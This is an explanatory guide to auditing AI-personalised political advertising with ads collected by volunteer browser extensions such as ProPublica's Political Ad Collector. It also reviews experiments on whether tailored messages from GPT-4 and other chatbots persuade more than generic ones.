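# Auditing AI-personalised persuasion with ads collected by volunteers

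## What volunteer ad collection is and what an audit has to establish

In volunteer ad collection, people agree to share the online ads they see, usually through a browser extension that copies the ads into an archive run by people outside the ad platforms. Reporters and researchers turned to it because hardly anyone can check an online ad except the people the platform shows it to. ProPublica, a non-profit American newsroom, began one of the best-known collections in 2017, with political ads on Facebook. Campaigns and companies now use AI to write ads, vary them from reader to reader and choose who sees them, and some chatbots show ads beside their answers. An audit is an outside check on who is trying to persuade whom, and how. Whether volunteers' copies can still serve as one depends on what they contain.

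Just before the 2018 US midterm elections, ProPublica and VICE News reported on a Facebook page called America Progress Now, which was urging progressives to vote for Green Party candidates in seven competitive Midwestern races. Some of its ads used pictures of Senator Bernie Sanders. Facebook's ad library, a public, searchable archive of ads the platform has carried, showed the page's spending so far (at least $1,000), the number of views (at least 108,000) and the label "Paid for by America Progress Now", but not the audience the advertiser had asked for. That information came from a participant in ProPublica's project, whose browser had copied one of the ads together with Facebook's note on why it had appeared. According to the note, the advertiser wanted to reach people whom Facebook classed as "very liberal".

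Daniel Kreiss, who studies political communication at the University of North Carolina, read the ads as an attempt to help Republicans by pulling Sanders supporters away from the Democrats. The targeting fits that reading, though a sincere Green campaigner might well have picked the same audience. The volunteer's copy could not establish who had paid. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces US campaign finance law, traced the page to an Arizona non-profit and a man who said he had placed the ads himself because he supported the candidates. It dismissed the case in 2020, citing the small sums. A year later, the Guardian reported that Rally Forge, a right-wing marketing firm, had run the campaign (summarised in Common Dreams, 2021).

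### Why ads with small audiences escape scrutiny

A misleading television ad reaches a large audience that includes the advertiser's opponents and the press. In its launch statement of September 2017, ProPublica contrasted this with a hypothetical Facebook ad aimed at 40-year-old female motorcyclists in Nashville, a group that Facebook estimated at 1,300 people. Such an ad would appear for a few hours, and probably only the motorcyclists would see it. ProPublica also had in mind the members of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign who had boasted of using Facebook posts about Hillary Clinton to discourage African Americans from voting. No outsider could establish whether those ads had run, what they had contained or who had received them.

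Edelson, Dey and colleagues gathered more than 1.3 million political ads from the libraries of Facebook, Google and Twitter for *An Analysis of United States Online Political Advertising Transparency* (2019). They found that 82% of the Facebook ads had cost less than $100 and took this as a sign of many small and probably highly targeted ads, although a low price can also mean a short run. Even a widely shown ad misses most people. In the weeks before the 2018 midterms, ProPublica had a panel of 3,588 people who each submitted at least five ads. The ad that reached the most panelists, a call to impeach Trump, was seen by 146 of them, or about 4%.

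Volunteer collection and the ad library both came out of alarm over the 2016 US election. Facebook acknowledged that a Russian "troll farm" had spent $100,000 on political ads during the campaign, and ProPublica released its extension the next day, starting with the German election of September 2017. In Britain, the group Who Targets Me had already used a similar plug-in to collect ads during the 2017 general election. Who Targets Me had 20,000 users by early 2019, according to Privacy International's *Facebook political advertising rules block transparency NGOs*.

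Facebook opened its library of US political ads in May 2018. The library named whoever claimed to have paid for each ad and broke down its viewers by age, gender and location, but it did not show whom the advertiser had chosen to target. ProPublica gave the example of an ad on the environmental benefits of nuclear power, which its sponsor had targeted at people interested in veganism. The library's breakdown would not have revealed this. Rob Leathern, a product director at Facebook, defended the breakdown, saying it "offers more transparency than the intent".

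Facebook blocked the extension from reading targeting information in January 2019, and researchers at New York University later took the project over and released a new extension in March 2020, according to The Markup's *Investigations and Tools*. In May 2022, Meta, Facebook's parent company, began publishing a separate dataset of the audiences that advertisers had requested, going back to August 2020. *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing* (2025) combines this dataset with the library to study climate advertising. The dataset covers only ads that Meta has classed as political or about social issues, so an ad that Meta fails to classify this way appears in neither the dataset nor the library.

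### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose a candidate for a state senate pays for a Facebook ad about the closure of a rural hospital, and asks Facebook to show it to women over 50 who live within thirty miles of the hospital. That request is the targeting. Facebook's software then shows the ad only to those it predicts will respond, perhaps mostly women over 65. This selection within the requested audience is the delivery. Each recorded showing of the ad to one person is an exposure, which the industry calls an impression. A woman who scrolls past the ad three times accounts for three exposures but only one "unique view".

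If a user opens the menu on an ad and clicks "Why am I seeing this?", she gets the ad explanation, a message listing some of the criteria used to show her the ad, such as her age and location. ProPublica's extension copied this message along with the ad.

The ad library will hold an entry for the hospital ad if Facebook recognises it as political. The entry might show that most viewers were women over 65. A reader cannot tell from this whether the candidate targeted women over 65 or Facebook's software delivered the ad mostly to them. For this reason, *Iterative Topic Taxonomy Induction with LLMs* (2025), an analysis of 8,047 US election ads from October 2024, treats the library's demographic figures as "delivery patterns" and not as evidence of targeting.

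Instead of recruiting volunteers, researchers can also open a test account, or sock puppet, that presents itself as a 60-year-old woman near the hospital, and record what it receives. This lets them control how the account behaves. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 such accounts on X after the 2024 US election, with an AI system choosing what each one liked and followed. Accounts with the same persona behaved by the same rules and differed only in the age, gender or location that X could see, so a difference in their feeds was evidence of how X responded to that trait. Researchers can't isolate a trait this way with recruited volunteers, because real 60-year-olds also behave differently from real 25-year-olds.

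The study looked at posts in the feed, however, and political ads are harder to catch with fake accounts. If a campaign targets its ads by uploading supporters' contact details, a fake account won't be on the list. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 62% of political ad impressions in the last weeks of the 2020 campaign relied on data that advertisers had supplied. This figure is for Facebook users in the comparison group, whose feeds the researchers left unaltered.

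In data donation, a user exports her own records from a service and gives them to researchers. A resident who had asked a chatbot about the hospital could donate that chat history, including conversations from before the researchers contacted her.

### Four uses of AI, and what each leaves on a screen

In AI-personalised persuasion, AI tailors the message to the recipient, chooses the recipient, or both. Discussions of it tend to conflate four practices that leave quite different evidence.

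AI may write an ad that then goes to everyone in the district. Such an ad is not personalised, but it is often counted as if it were. A volunteer's screen shows the finished ad, but usually not how the campaign made it. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) examined websites, X posts and emails from 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. It found that detectable AI content rose over the period and that campaigns often did not disclose their use of it. These findings cover only content that detection software flagged as AI-generated. The software makes errors, and the study had to exclude every text under 70 tokens (roughly fifty words), a limit that would also rule out many short ads.

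AI may also produce tailored versions, each for a particular person or group. Campaigns did this by hand long before. Jeremy Merrill and Derek Willis (2018) found in ProPublica's archive that Don Norcross, a congressman from New Jersey, showed ads about the environment to constituents who liked "beaches" and ads about LGBTQ rights to those who liked "politics & social issues". A campaign for a crime victims' law in Georgia showed a Republican politician to people interested in the Republican Party and a Democrat to those interested in the Democratic Party. AI makes each additional version cheaper to produce. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) cites earlier work in which GPT-based models wrote ad copy for particular personas as well as people did. Each recipient sees one version and no sign that others exist. The tailoring becomes visible only when an archive holds copies from people in different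 groups and someone compares them. As a campaign runs more versions, fewer people see each one.

When AI decides who sees an ad, the only trace on a viewer's screen is the ad itself, so patterns in delivery have to be found in counts across many people. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026) compared the shares of men and women among viewers of about 110,000 Facebook and Instagram ads from the 2024 European elections, none of them explicitly targeted by gender. After adjustment for the ads' content, timing, age targeting and country, the male share minus the female share was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties than for other parties, which means the male share was about three points higher. The effect is modest and its cause is uncertain. A party that uploads a list of mostly male supporters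 could produce a similar skew without Meta's software contributing to it, and Bär and colleagues write only that the association "may reflect" bias in delivery.

The remaining practice is conversation, in which a chatbot argues with the person or recommends something to her and adjusts as she replies. The whole exchange appears on screen as text, but that text may not reveal the persuasion. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) found that the main commercial systems, as their owners documented them in May 2026, kept ads labelled and separate from the chatbot's answer. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, for example, placed them below it. A volunteer can copy such an ad much as she would one on Facebook. But experiments have shown that users often fail to notice ads woven into the answer itself, and a sponsor could also influence which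 facts the answer stresses without having any product named. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the difference between the probability that the system recommends a product with the sponsor's intervention and the probability that it would have done so without it. A saved conversation is a single outcome from one of those two conditions, so it cannot reveal the difference by itself.

### The five questions

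An audit of any of these practices has to establish what someone said, who said it, to whom, why it went to those people, and what effect it had. The three possible sources of evidence compare as follows for an ordinary ad on a platform such as Facebook.

| Question | Volunteer archive | Ad library | Platform's internal records |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the message? | Yes, if the ad reached a volunteer | Yes, if the platform classed the ad as political | Yes |
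| Who sent it? | The name on the label | The name on the label, on some platforms with a checked ID number | Payment and identity details, which may still lead to a front |
| Who received it? | Only the volunteers, and their traits only if they share them | Totals by age, gender and place | The accounts that saw it |
| Why those people? | Part of the targeting, from the ad explanation | Little or nothing; Meta has a separate targeting dataset | The full targeting request and the workings of delivery |
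| What effect did it have? | No | No | Only with an experiment |

Neither public source reliably identifies an ad's sender, because a volunteer's copy and a library entry reproduce the same label. In 2018 Facebook let advertisers write that label themselves. VICE News got approval for ads "Paid for by Mike Pence", then the vice-president, and Facebook admitted to ProPublica that it had no way to check such labels at scale. Edelson and colleagues noted that Google at that time also required a federal election or tax number and verified it.

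Who received an ad and why they received it are separate questions. ProPublica's first extension was almost completely anonymous, so the archive often held the advertiser's criteria for an ad but nothing about the person who had seen it. The 2018 panel supplied this missing information by linking each member's ads to their survey answers on age, politics and race.

An auditor can detect some of the most serious abuses only by knowing both an ad's message and its audience. In James Gordon's interview *Jeremy Merrill*, Merrill, a ProPublica developer, saw little wrong with a campaign that talks about Medicare to older voters and about schools to parents, as long as it says both in public somewhere. He was looking for a campaign that promises older voters it will preserve Social Security and Medicare but tells conservatives it will consider changing the rules to cut the deficit. Each ad would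 look unremarkable on its own, so an auditor would need both ads and their audiences to spot the conflict.

Collecting copies of ads, however many, cannot show what effect they had. That requires comparing people who saw the ads with similar people who did not. Allcott and colleagues could do this because Meta took part. For the six weeks before the 2020 US election, they removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen groups within samples of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. They detected no effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or views of the candidates, and could rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations for knowledge and polarisation. But they measured the combined effect of ads in the last weeks of a campaign that almost everyone was already following. Most presidential ads went to the party's own supporters, and more of them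 asked for donations than tried to persuade. The result is therefore weak evidence about how an undecided voter would respond to a message that AI has written to suit her.

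## What to look for: AI-made ads, tailored versions and how much tailoring persuades

The Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks US election advertising, counts political ads made wholly or partly with AI. By 11 October 2026 it had found 220 in the midterm campaigns, with total spending of more than $137 million (Rogelberg 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). In the 2024 campaigns it had detected less than $50,000 of spending on such ads.

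The project searches for AI-made ads rather than testing every ad. According to its first release on the subject, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026), it followed news reports, searched for ads carrying an AI disclaimer and watched for deepfakes, which are videos in which someone appears to do or say something they never did. By September, when it published *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), its coders were also flagging ads that looked AI-made for the team to confirm. The count covers broadcast television, streaming on connected televisions and digital venues. AdImpact, a commercial ad tracker, estimates the spending. The October row below also draws on *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026), which adds that the ads ran in 34 states.

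| Count published | Ads | Spending | Republican or conservative share of ads | Democratic or liberal share of ads | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) reported the $187 million total from the journalism institute Poynter, with 90% of the ads coming from Republican-affiliated groups. That percentage is hard to reconcile with the earlier rows, because raising the Republican share of ads from 81% to 90% would have required about 200 new ads in the final weeks, all Republican. The figure may refer to spending, since Republicans already accounted for 88% of spending in October.

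The project's coders had only just begun in May, so the rise from 33 ads to 164 partly reflects better searching. The falling share of ads with a disclaimer has a similar weakness, because a search that starts from disclaimers will find many ads that have them. Still, unlabelled ads made up 69% of the ads and 78% of the spending in September.

None of this shows whom the advertisers targeted, so it can't be used to tell an AI-made ad that ran statewide from one that a campaign made for a particular group. A count built on news reports and staff viewing will also pick up expensive, conspicuous ads and miss cheap ones with small audiences. The October figures average more than $600,000 per ad, whereas Edelson and colleagues found that most political ads on Facebook cost less than $100.

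### Recognising an AI-made ad

During the Texas Senate race, the group Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-generated content mocking the Democrat James Talarico. PolitiFact described one in which a lifelike Talarico says that Jesus was "a radical feminist". Anyone can identify the ad as a fabrication by checking whether Talarico gave that speech. But campaigns also use AI to make generic shots, such as a handshake, that would once have come from a stock library, and there is no record to check these against. Michael Franz, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, said that the project catches the obvious deepfakes but misses "less obvious uses of AI".

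An advertiser's own disclosure is the easiest sign of AI use to collect. Disclosure depends heavily on the law, and the United States has no federal rule requiring it. In *The AI Election Ad Surge*, an opinion piece for a trade magazine, Divya Sridhar (2026) counted 31 states with laws on election deepfakes by June 2026, of which 28 generally require some disclosure. These laws may not apply to an advertiser who used AI only to write the text. A disclaimer can also overstate AI's role, since it may refer to a trivial edit in an ad otherwise made by people.

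Platform labels often depend on what advertisers declare. In late 2023 Google began requiring political advertisers to declare realistic synthetic depictions of people or events, and Meta followed in early 2024. If an advertiser doesn't declare them, the ad may go unlabelled. The label also sits outside the ad's image and text, so a browser extension has to copy it separately.

Provenance data is more precise where it survives. Some AI tools attach a signed record to the file they produce, stating which tool made or altered it. An auditor who has the original file can check the signature. A screenshot does not contain this record, and Sridhar warns that provenance and disclosure data can be lost as an ad passes between campaigns, agencies, platforms and publishers. An auditor can therefore treat a valid record as good evidence of AI use but can infer almost nothing from a missing one.

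Human coders are best at spotting AI-made ads when they show video of well-known people, and worst when the ads are text. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) report an experiment with GPT-4, described below, in which they asked readers to say who had probably written the message they were shown. Readers of tailored messages were three percentage points more likely to answer "AI" than readers of generic ones. That difference is far too small to help a coder judge a single ad.

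Automated detectors can process a whole archive, apart from the shortest ads. Their false alarms matter more than they seem to. Take an archive of 10,000 ads, 500 of them AI-written, and a detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. It flags 450 AI-written ads and 190 human-written ones, so about three in ten of its accusations are wrong. The auditor can still estimate the overall share of AI-written ads, provided the two error rates are known from ads of certain origin:

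share of AI-written ads = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.05, the correct 5%. A detector can therefore be good enough to estimate the share of AI-made ads in the archive but too unreliable to accuse a particular campaign. It makes sense to store each sign in its own field (disclosed, labelled, signed, coded, flagged) rather than merge them into one yes or no, because a later reader may trust only some of them.

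### Grouping the versions of one ad

Advertising platforms have long assembled ads from parts. Google's responsive search ads accept up to 15 headlines and four descriptions, and Google's software picks which to show together. Showing three headlines and two descriptions at a time allows 32,760 arrangements. Meta has a similar tool for combining images, headlines and text. Since 2023 both companies have also offered generative tools that reword the advertiser's text or make new images and backgrounds from its material. Meta barred political advertisers from its generative tools in November 2023, but a campaign can write variants with any outside chatbot and upload them. Sridhar, a trade writer, says the tools let campaigns turn one approved ad into "hundreds of audience-specific variations", but does not measure how many campaigns do this.

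Suppose the state senate candidate with the hospital ad supplies 5 headlines, 5 images and 4 calls to action, such as "Sign the petition" or "Donate". These combine into 100 versions. An archive that counts each combination as a new ad will list 100 ads, although the campaign made only 14 parts.

To group versions of the same ad, the auditor splits each copy into its parts and records the sponsor and the page that the ad links to. Removing differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation is enough to match identical headlines. For headlines that AI has reworded, software can convert each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compare the lists. The auditor sets the cut-off for a match after checking a sample of pairs by hand. Images can be matched with a perceptual hash, a short fingerprint that barely changes when a platform resizes or compresses the picture. Two ads belong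 to the same family if they have the same sponsor and a matching headline or image. A shared "Donate" button shouldn't count, since it would group nearly all of a campaign's ads together.

Grouping also makes small samples usable. Suppose volunteers record 60 exposures, spread evenly at random over the 100 versions. The archive would then contain an average of 100 × (1 − 0.99^60), or about 45, different versions, most of them seen only once, which is too few exposures per version to compare audiences. But each headline appears in 20 of the 100 versions, so it should be recorded about 12 times. If "Your emergency room is closing" accounts for 10 of the 30 exposures among volunteers over 50 and 2 of the 30 among younger ones, the difference is worth investigating. The auditor should also check that the ten exposures didn't come from two people who each saw the same ad five times.

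Loose matching can hide conflicting promises. Software that compares meaning may treat "She will protect Medicare" and "She will reform Medicare" as near-duplicates, but Jeremy Merrill hoped to find conflicts between promises to different groups in ProPublica's archive. The family is useful for counting, but the archive has to keep the original wording of every version. A large family also doesn't prove tailoring, because a campaign may show its 100 versions at random to learn which gets the most clicks, or let the platform's delivery software choose which version each person sees.

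### Does tailoring make a message more persuasive?

The early experiments disagree, partly because they compared tailored messages with different alternatives. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) took ten political ads that had run on Facebook in the UK and used a language model to score how well each suited people high in openness to experience, a personality trait that involves preferring the new to the familiar. Participants, 440 in one study and 804 in a repeat, rated how persuasive each ad was and answered a personality questionnaire. The researchers put the participants' and ads' openness scores on a common scale and measured the mismatch between a person and an ad as the absolute difference between their scores.

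Ratings fell as the mismatch grew, by 0.07 per unit in the first study and 0.08 in the repeat. GPT-3 and ChatGPT then rewrote ads in versions for people high and low in openness, and about 800 new participants rated each model's set. The slope was 0.01 for GPT-3, just short of statistical significance, and 0.03 for ChatGPT. The researchers' simulation suggests that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would move 2,490 of every 100,000 people past the midpoint of the rating scale. Participants rated how persuasive the ads were, but the researchers did not measure whether the ads changed anyone's opinion. Simchon and colleagues defend this measure by citing an earlier meta-analysis, which found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and attitudes or intentions. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues,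 2025) reports three further studies in which pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of the matched ads.

Hackenburg and Margetts measured opinions in an experiment with 8,587 people. Their web application gave GPT-4 a participant's answers about demographics and politics, and GPT-4 immediately wrote a message of about 200 words tailored to that person. Other participants got a message tailored to the wrong traits, or the best generic case that GPT-4 could make. Averaged over four issues, the correctly tailored messages moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points and the generic ones by 6.20, a difference that chance could explain. On sanctions against China and support for NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse than the generic ones. Tailoring to nine traits worked no better than tailoring to one.

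A study can make tailoring look effective by comparing it only with wrongly tailored messages. On NATO, the generic message scored 8.37 points, correct tailoring 5.62 and wrong tailoring 0.96. A study that had run only the two tailored conditions would have found a large benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have represented the beliefs of particular groups crudely, and so produced stereotyped or off-putting appeals. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they agreed with critics that the result does not show AI tailoring to be ineffective in general, since they had tested one model with one style of prompt.

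The result most often cited on the other side comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues. In the experiment, 900 people debated a topic online against a human or GPT-4, and some opponents received the participant's age, gender, education and similar details. With those details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement after the debate by 81% relative to human opponents, with a confidence interval from 26% to 161%. Without them, it was not reliably more persuasive than the humans. One significant and one non-significant result don't establish that the details made GPT-4 more persuasive. The direct test would compare GPT-4 with the details against GPT-4 without them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to physiological signals, compares the debate result with larger studies in which tailoring added little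 to a strong generic prompt.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, made that direct comparison on a much larger scale. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The researchers personalised the chatbots in three ways: by putting the participant's starting opinion and reasons into the prompt, by training models on conversations that included personal details, and by using a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person. Together these increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

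Other changes increased persuasion much more. Prompting the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply asking it to be persuasive. Choosing each reply with a model trained to predict opinion change added 2.32 points for open-source models, but only 0.63 for the leading commercial ones. The August 2024 and March 2025 releases of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points, which the researchers attribute to the training OpenAI applied after the initial stage. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

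Another large 2025 study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* by Lin and colleagues, examined the same question in real elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. It likewise found that the chatbots changed preferences mainly through factual claims and evidence, some of them false, rather than sophisticated psychological techniques.

| Study | Tailored message compared with | What tailoring added |
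|---|---|---|
| Simchon and colleagues | Ads that fitted the reader's personality less well | Slightly higher ratings in three of four studies |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | A generic message from the same model | Nothing detectable on average, and a loss on two of four issues |
| Salvi and colleagues | Human debaters | 81% higher odds of agreement, for AI and tailoring combined |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | The same chatbots without personal data | 0.43 percentage points |

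Smaller studies have also had mixed results. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle and colleagues, 2025) found that AI messages shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 points, with no evidence that customised messages did better than a single generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that personalised donation appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of two studies, while appeals personalised to the wrong traits did worst in both. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) could not settle the question because it found only one study that explicitly used personalisation.

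The 0.43-point figure measures what a profile adds when a chatbot can already respond to a person's particular objections, so both sides of the comparison contained some tailoring. It's weaker evidence about short Facebook ads, which can be tailored only with data collected beforehand. Most of these experiments also used only a handful of survey answers for tailoring, and a company that holds years of someone's searches or chats might persuade more effectively.

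### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, is the successor to the chatbot study. In its four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations. The AI systems used the fact-heavy prompt that had done best in 2025. The researchers compared them with ordinary crowd workers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight paid hours to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers.

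Forty-three debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed, about 50 words every minute and a half, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12.

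The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups of humans and AI systems were across 13 experimental conditions. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false. The evidence that making more claims caused the greater persuasion is good but incomplete, because the speed limit also changed the length and pace of the messages. The researchers mention that a longer list of arguments may be more likely to include one that suits a given listener. If so, the AI would get some of the benefit of tailoring without knowing anything about the person.

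In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

These effects mostly faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, 2,782 participants rated their opinions again. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the fundraising chats. The opinion result still matters for elections, where a message may need to work for only a few days. But the participants were paid, and the original conversations lasted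 a median of 14 minutes, which is longer than all but a few voters will spend with a campaign's chatbot.

### What this means for the design of an audit

If the number of claims and the training of the model affect persuasion more than a profile of the recipient does, an audit that looks only at targeting will miss the larger cause. Such an audit would find nothing if a campaign gave everyone the same fact-heavy chatbot, which could be done without personal data. The collector therefore has to keep generic messages as well as narrowly targeted ones, and the analysis has to cover the claims in the messages.

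In the 2025 experiments, GPT-4o's counts of checkable claims correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. The 2026 study used software to extract claims and then check them by web search. An auditor could run the same procedure on a volunteer archive, with human checks on a sample, and report the number of claims per message and the share that are false. For short ads, the share of false claims will be more useful than the count, since nobody has shown that a thirty-word ad persuades better with three claims than with one.

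A browser extension that recognises only ads would also miss AI conversations with voters. The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues notes that campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold such conversations by text. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model.

The audit should still cover targeting, because it can do harm even if tailoring doesn't make ads more persuasive. A candidate who makes incompatible promises to two groups deceives them even if neither promise wins a vote, and an ad that gives one neighbourhood the wrong polling date does harm because of who receives it. Small gains in persuasion can also add up when a tailored version costs almost nothing to produce.

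For conversations, the archive should record the date and, where the service shows it, the exact model version. The two releases of GPT-4o that differed by 3.50 points in persuasiveness shared a name, so recording only "GPT-4o" would not distinguish them.

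## Building the collector and recruiting volunteers

An ad may stay on a volunteer's screen for only a few seconds, so the software has to copy it automatically. ProPublica's extension, the Political Ad Collector, ran in the background of Chrome or Firefox while volunteers used Facebook. For example, a hypothetical state senate candidate, Ellen Marsh, might target an ad about a rural hospital at women over 50 living nearby, and the ad might reach a 58-year-old volunteer one morning in October 2018.

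### One ad's path into the archive

The extension had to tell ads apart from posts by the volunteer's friends. Facebook labels its ads "Sponsored", so the extension searched the page for that word. This search breaks easily, because Facebook can disguise the word in the page's code and because some ads have a different label. *Facebook Ads Monitor* (Silva, Vaz de Melo and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar extension for Brazil's 2018 election, which searched for the Portuguese equivalent of "Sponsored". It missed all official campaign ads because their label also included the words "Electoral Propaganda".

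After finding the label, ProPublica's extension copied the ad's text, links and picture. It then opened the menu in the ad's top right corner and copied the ad explanation, according to ProPublica. For the hospital ad, the explanation might be that Ellen Marsh wanted to reach women aged 50 and older who live near the hospital.

According to ProPublica, the extension also removed details that could identify the volunteer or her friends, including Facebook ID numbers, tiny tracking images, the names and profile links of friends who had liked the ad, and any comments. It removed the tags that advertisers attach to their links, too. Notes in the source code of ProPublica's *Facebook Political Ad Collector* (2017) show that the developers considered keeping these tags because they do not identify the reader and sometimes describe the ad. The tags would help anyone looking for tailored versions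 of an ad, since a tag such as "women50-b" might be the campaign's own name for a version.

What remained went to ProPublica's server, where a classifier estimated the probability that the ad was political. It used Naive Bayes, a method long familiar from spam filters. ProPublica had trained it on posts from parties, candidates and issue groups, and on posts from big stores and other companies. The method compares how often each word appears in the two collections and multiplies the results, as if the words occurred independently:

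odds that the ad is political = starting odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

Suppose "senate" is 15 times as common in the political posts as in the commercial ones, "hospital" 4 times and "petition" 3 times, while "closing" is only half as common, because shops advertise closing-down sales. With starting odds of 1 to 10, the odds that the hospital ad is political are 0.1 × 15 × 4 × 3 × 0.5 = 9, or 9 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9.

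ProPublica's published dataset includes only ads that scored at least 0.7, so the hospital ad is included. A version without the word "senate" would have odds of 0.6 to 1, a probability of about 0.38, and would be left out even though the same candidate paid for it. A campaign that asks a chatbot to reword its ad for people who dislike politics could easily produce such a version without meaning to hide anything.

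Volunteers helped correct the classifier. The extension showed them ads from their own feeds and from other people's, and asked whether each was political or normal. ProPublica used the votes as more training data, so the classifier could learn the vocabulary of groups missing from the original posts. A single "normal" vote did not remove an ad. Ads that passed went into a public, searchable database, where volunteers could also see political ads aimed at people unlike them.

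### What the published record holds

ProPublica describes more than twenty fields for each ad. The main ones are below, with invented values for the hospital ad.

| Field | What it contains | Hospital ad |
|---|---|---|
| id | Facebook's number for the post | 104233 |
| message | The ad's text | "Your emergency room is closing. Sign the petition." |
| paid_for_by | The payer named in Facebook's required disclosure | Friends of Ellen Marsh |
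| created_at | When the collector first recorded the ad | 12 October, 09:14 |
| updated_at | The latest exposure or the latest vote | 20 October, 18:02 |
| impressions | How many exposures the collector recorded | 7 |
| political, not_political | Volunteers' votes | 3 and 1 |
| political_probability | The classifier's score | 0.9 |
| targets | The criteria taken from the ad explanation | Women, 50 and older, near the hospital |
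| targetedness | An estimate of how narrow the targeting is | Higher than for an ad aimed at all adults |

Some of these fields are easy to misread. The impressions field counts exposures, not people. The date in updated_at may be the day someone voted on the ad, so it does not reliably show when the ad last ran. ProPublica used targetedness to sort search results, and its description of the data gives no formula for it. The field is therefore useful for finding interesting ads but a poor basis for statistics.

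The 0.7 cut-off also prevents later researchers from calculating what share of volunteers' ads were political, or from trying a looser cut-off, because the dataset leaves out everything below it. But publishing a dataset does require some strictness. When Silva and colleagues had people label 10,000 ads from their Brazilian volunteers, only 233 were political. Their neural network, with the usual cut-off of 0.5, caught 96% of political ads and wrongly flagged 8% of the others. At those rates, it would flag about 220 of the 10,000 ads correctly and about 780 wrongly.

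Silva and colleagues therefore raised the cut-off to 0.97, which reduced the false-alarm rate to 1%, but their classifier then caught only 78% of the political ads. Naive Bayes, the simpler method that ProPublica used, caught 85% at the same false-alarm rate. Auditors can keep every ad with its score and apply the cut-off only to the ads they publish, so that they can still change the cut-off later.

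### From ProPublica to Ad Observer

According to ProPublica, by January 2019 the project had more than 16,000 participants and had collected over 100,000 political ads. It had recruited abroad through partner newsrooms, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung in Germany, the Guardian in Australia and Information in Denmark, which asked their readers to take part.

The Globe and Mail, a Canadian newspaper, took over the extension in June 2019, repaired it after Facebook had blocked it, and used it to cover that autumn's federal election. Quartz, an American business news site, followed before the 2020 US election. It put Jeremy Merrill, who had worked on the code for years, in charge of monitoring the ads. The extension then moved to New York University, which renamed it Ad Observer.

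Ad Observer now has few users. In August 2026 the Chrome store page for the Online Political Ads Transparency Project's *Ad Observer*, the listing that NYU inherited, showed 2,000 users. The Firefox page for the Online Political Transparency Project's *Ad Observer*, which also covers YouTube, showed 556 in June. Both versions date from November 2022, and Facebook changes its page code often, so some of these copies may no longer collect anything. Who Targets Me has kept more users. Who Targets Me's *We make online political ads more transparent* reports over 100,000 total installations, and in April 2026 its Chrome page showed 10,000 users and a last update in October 2024.

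### Anonymous ads or linked profiles

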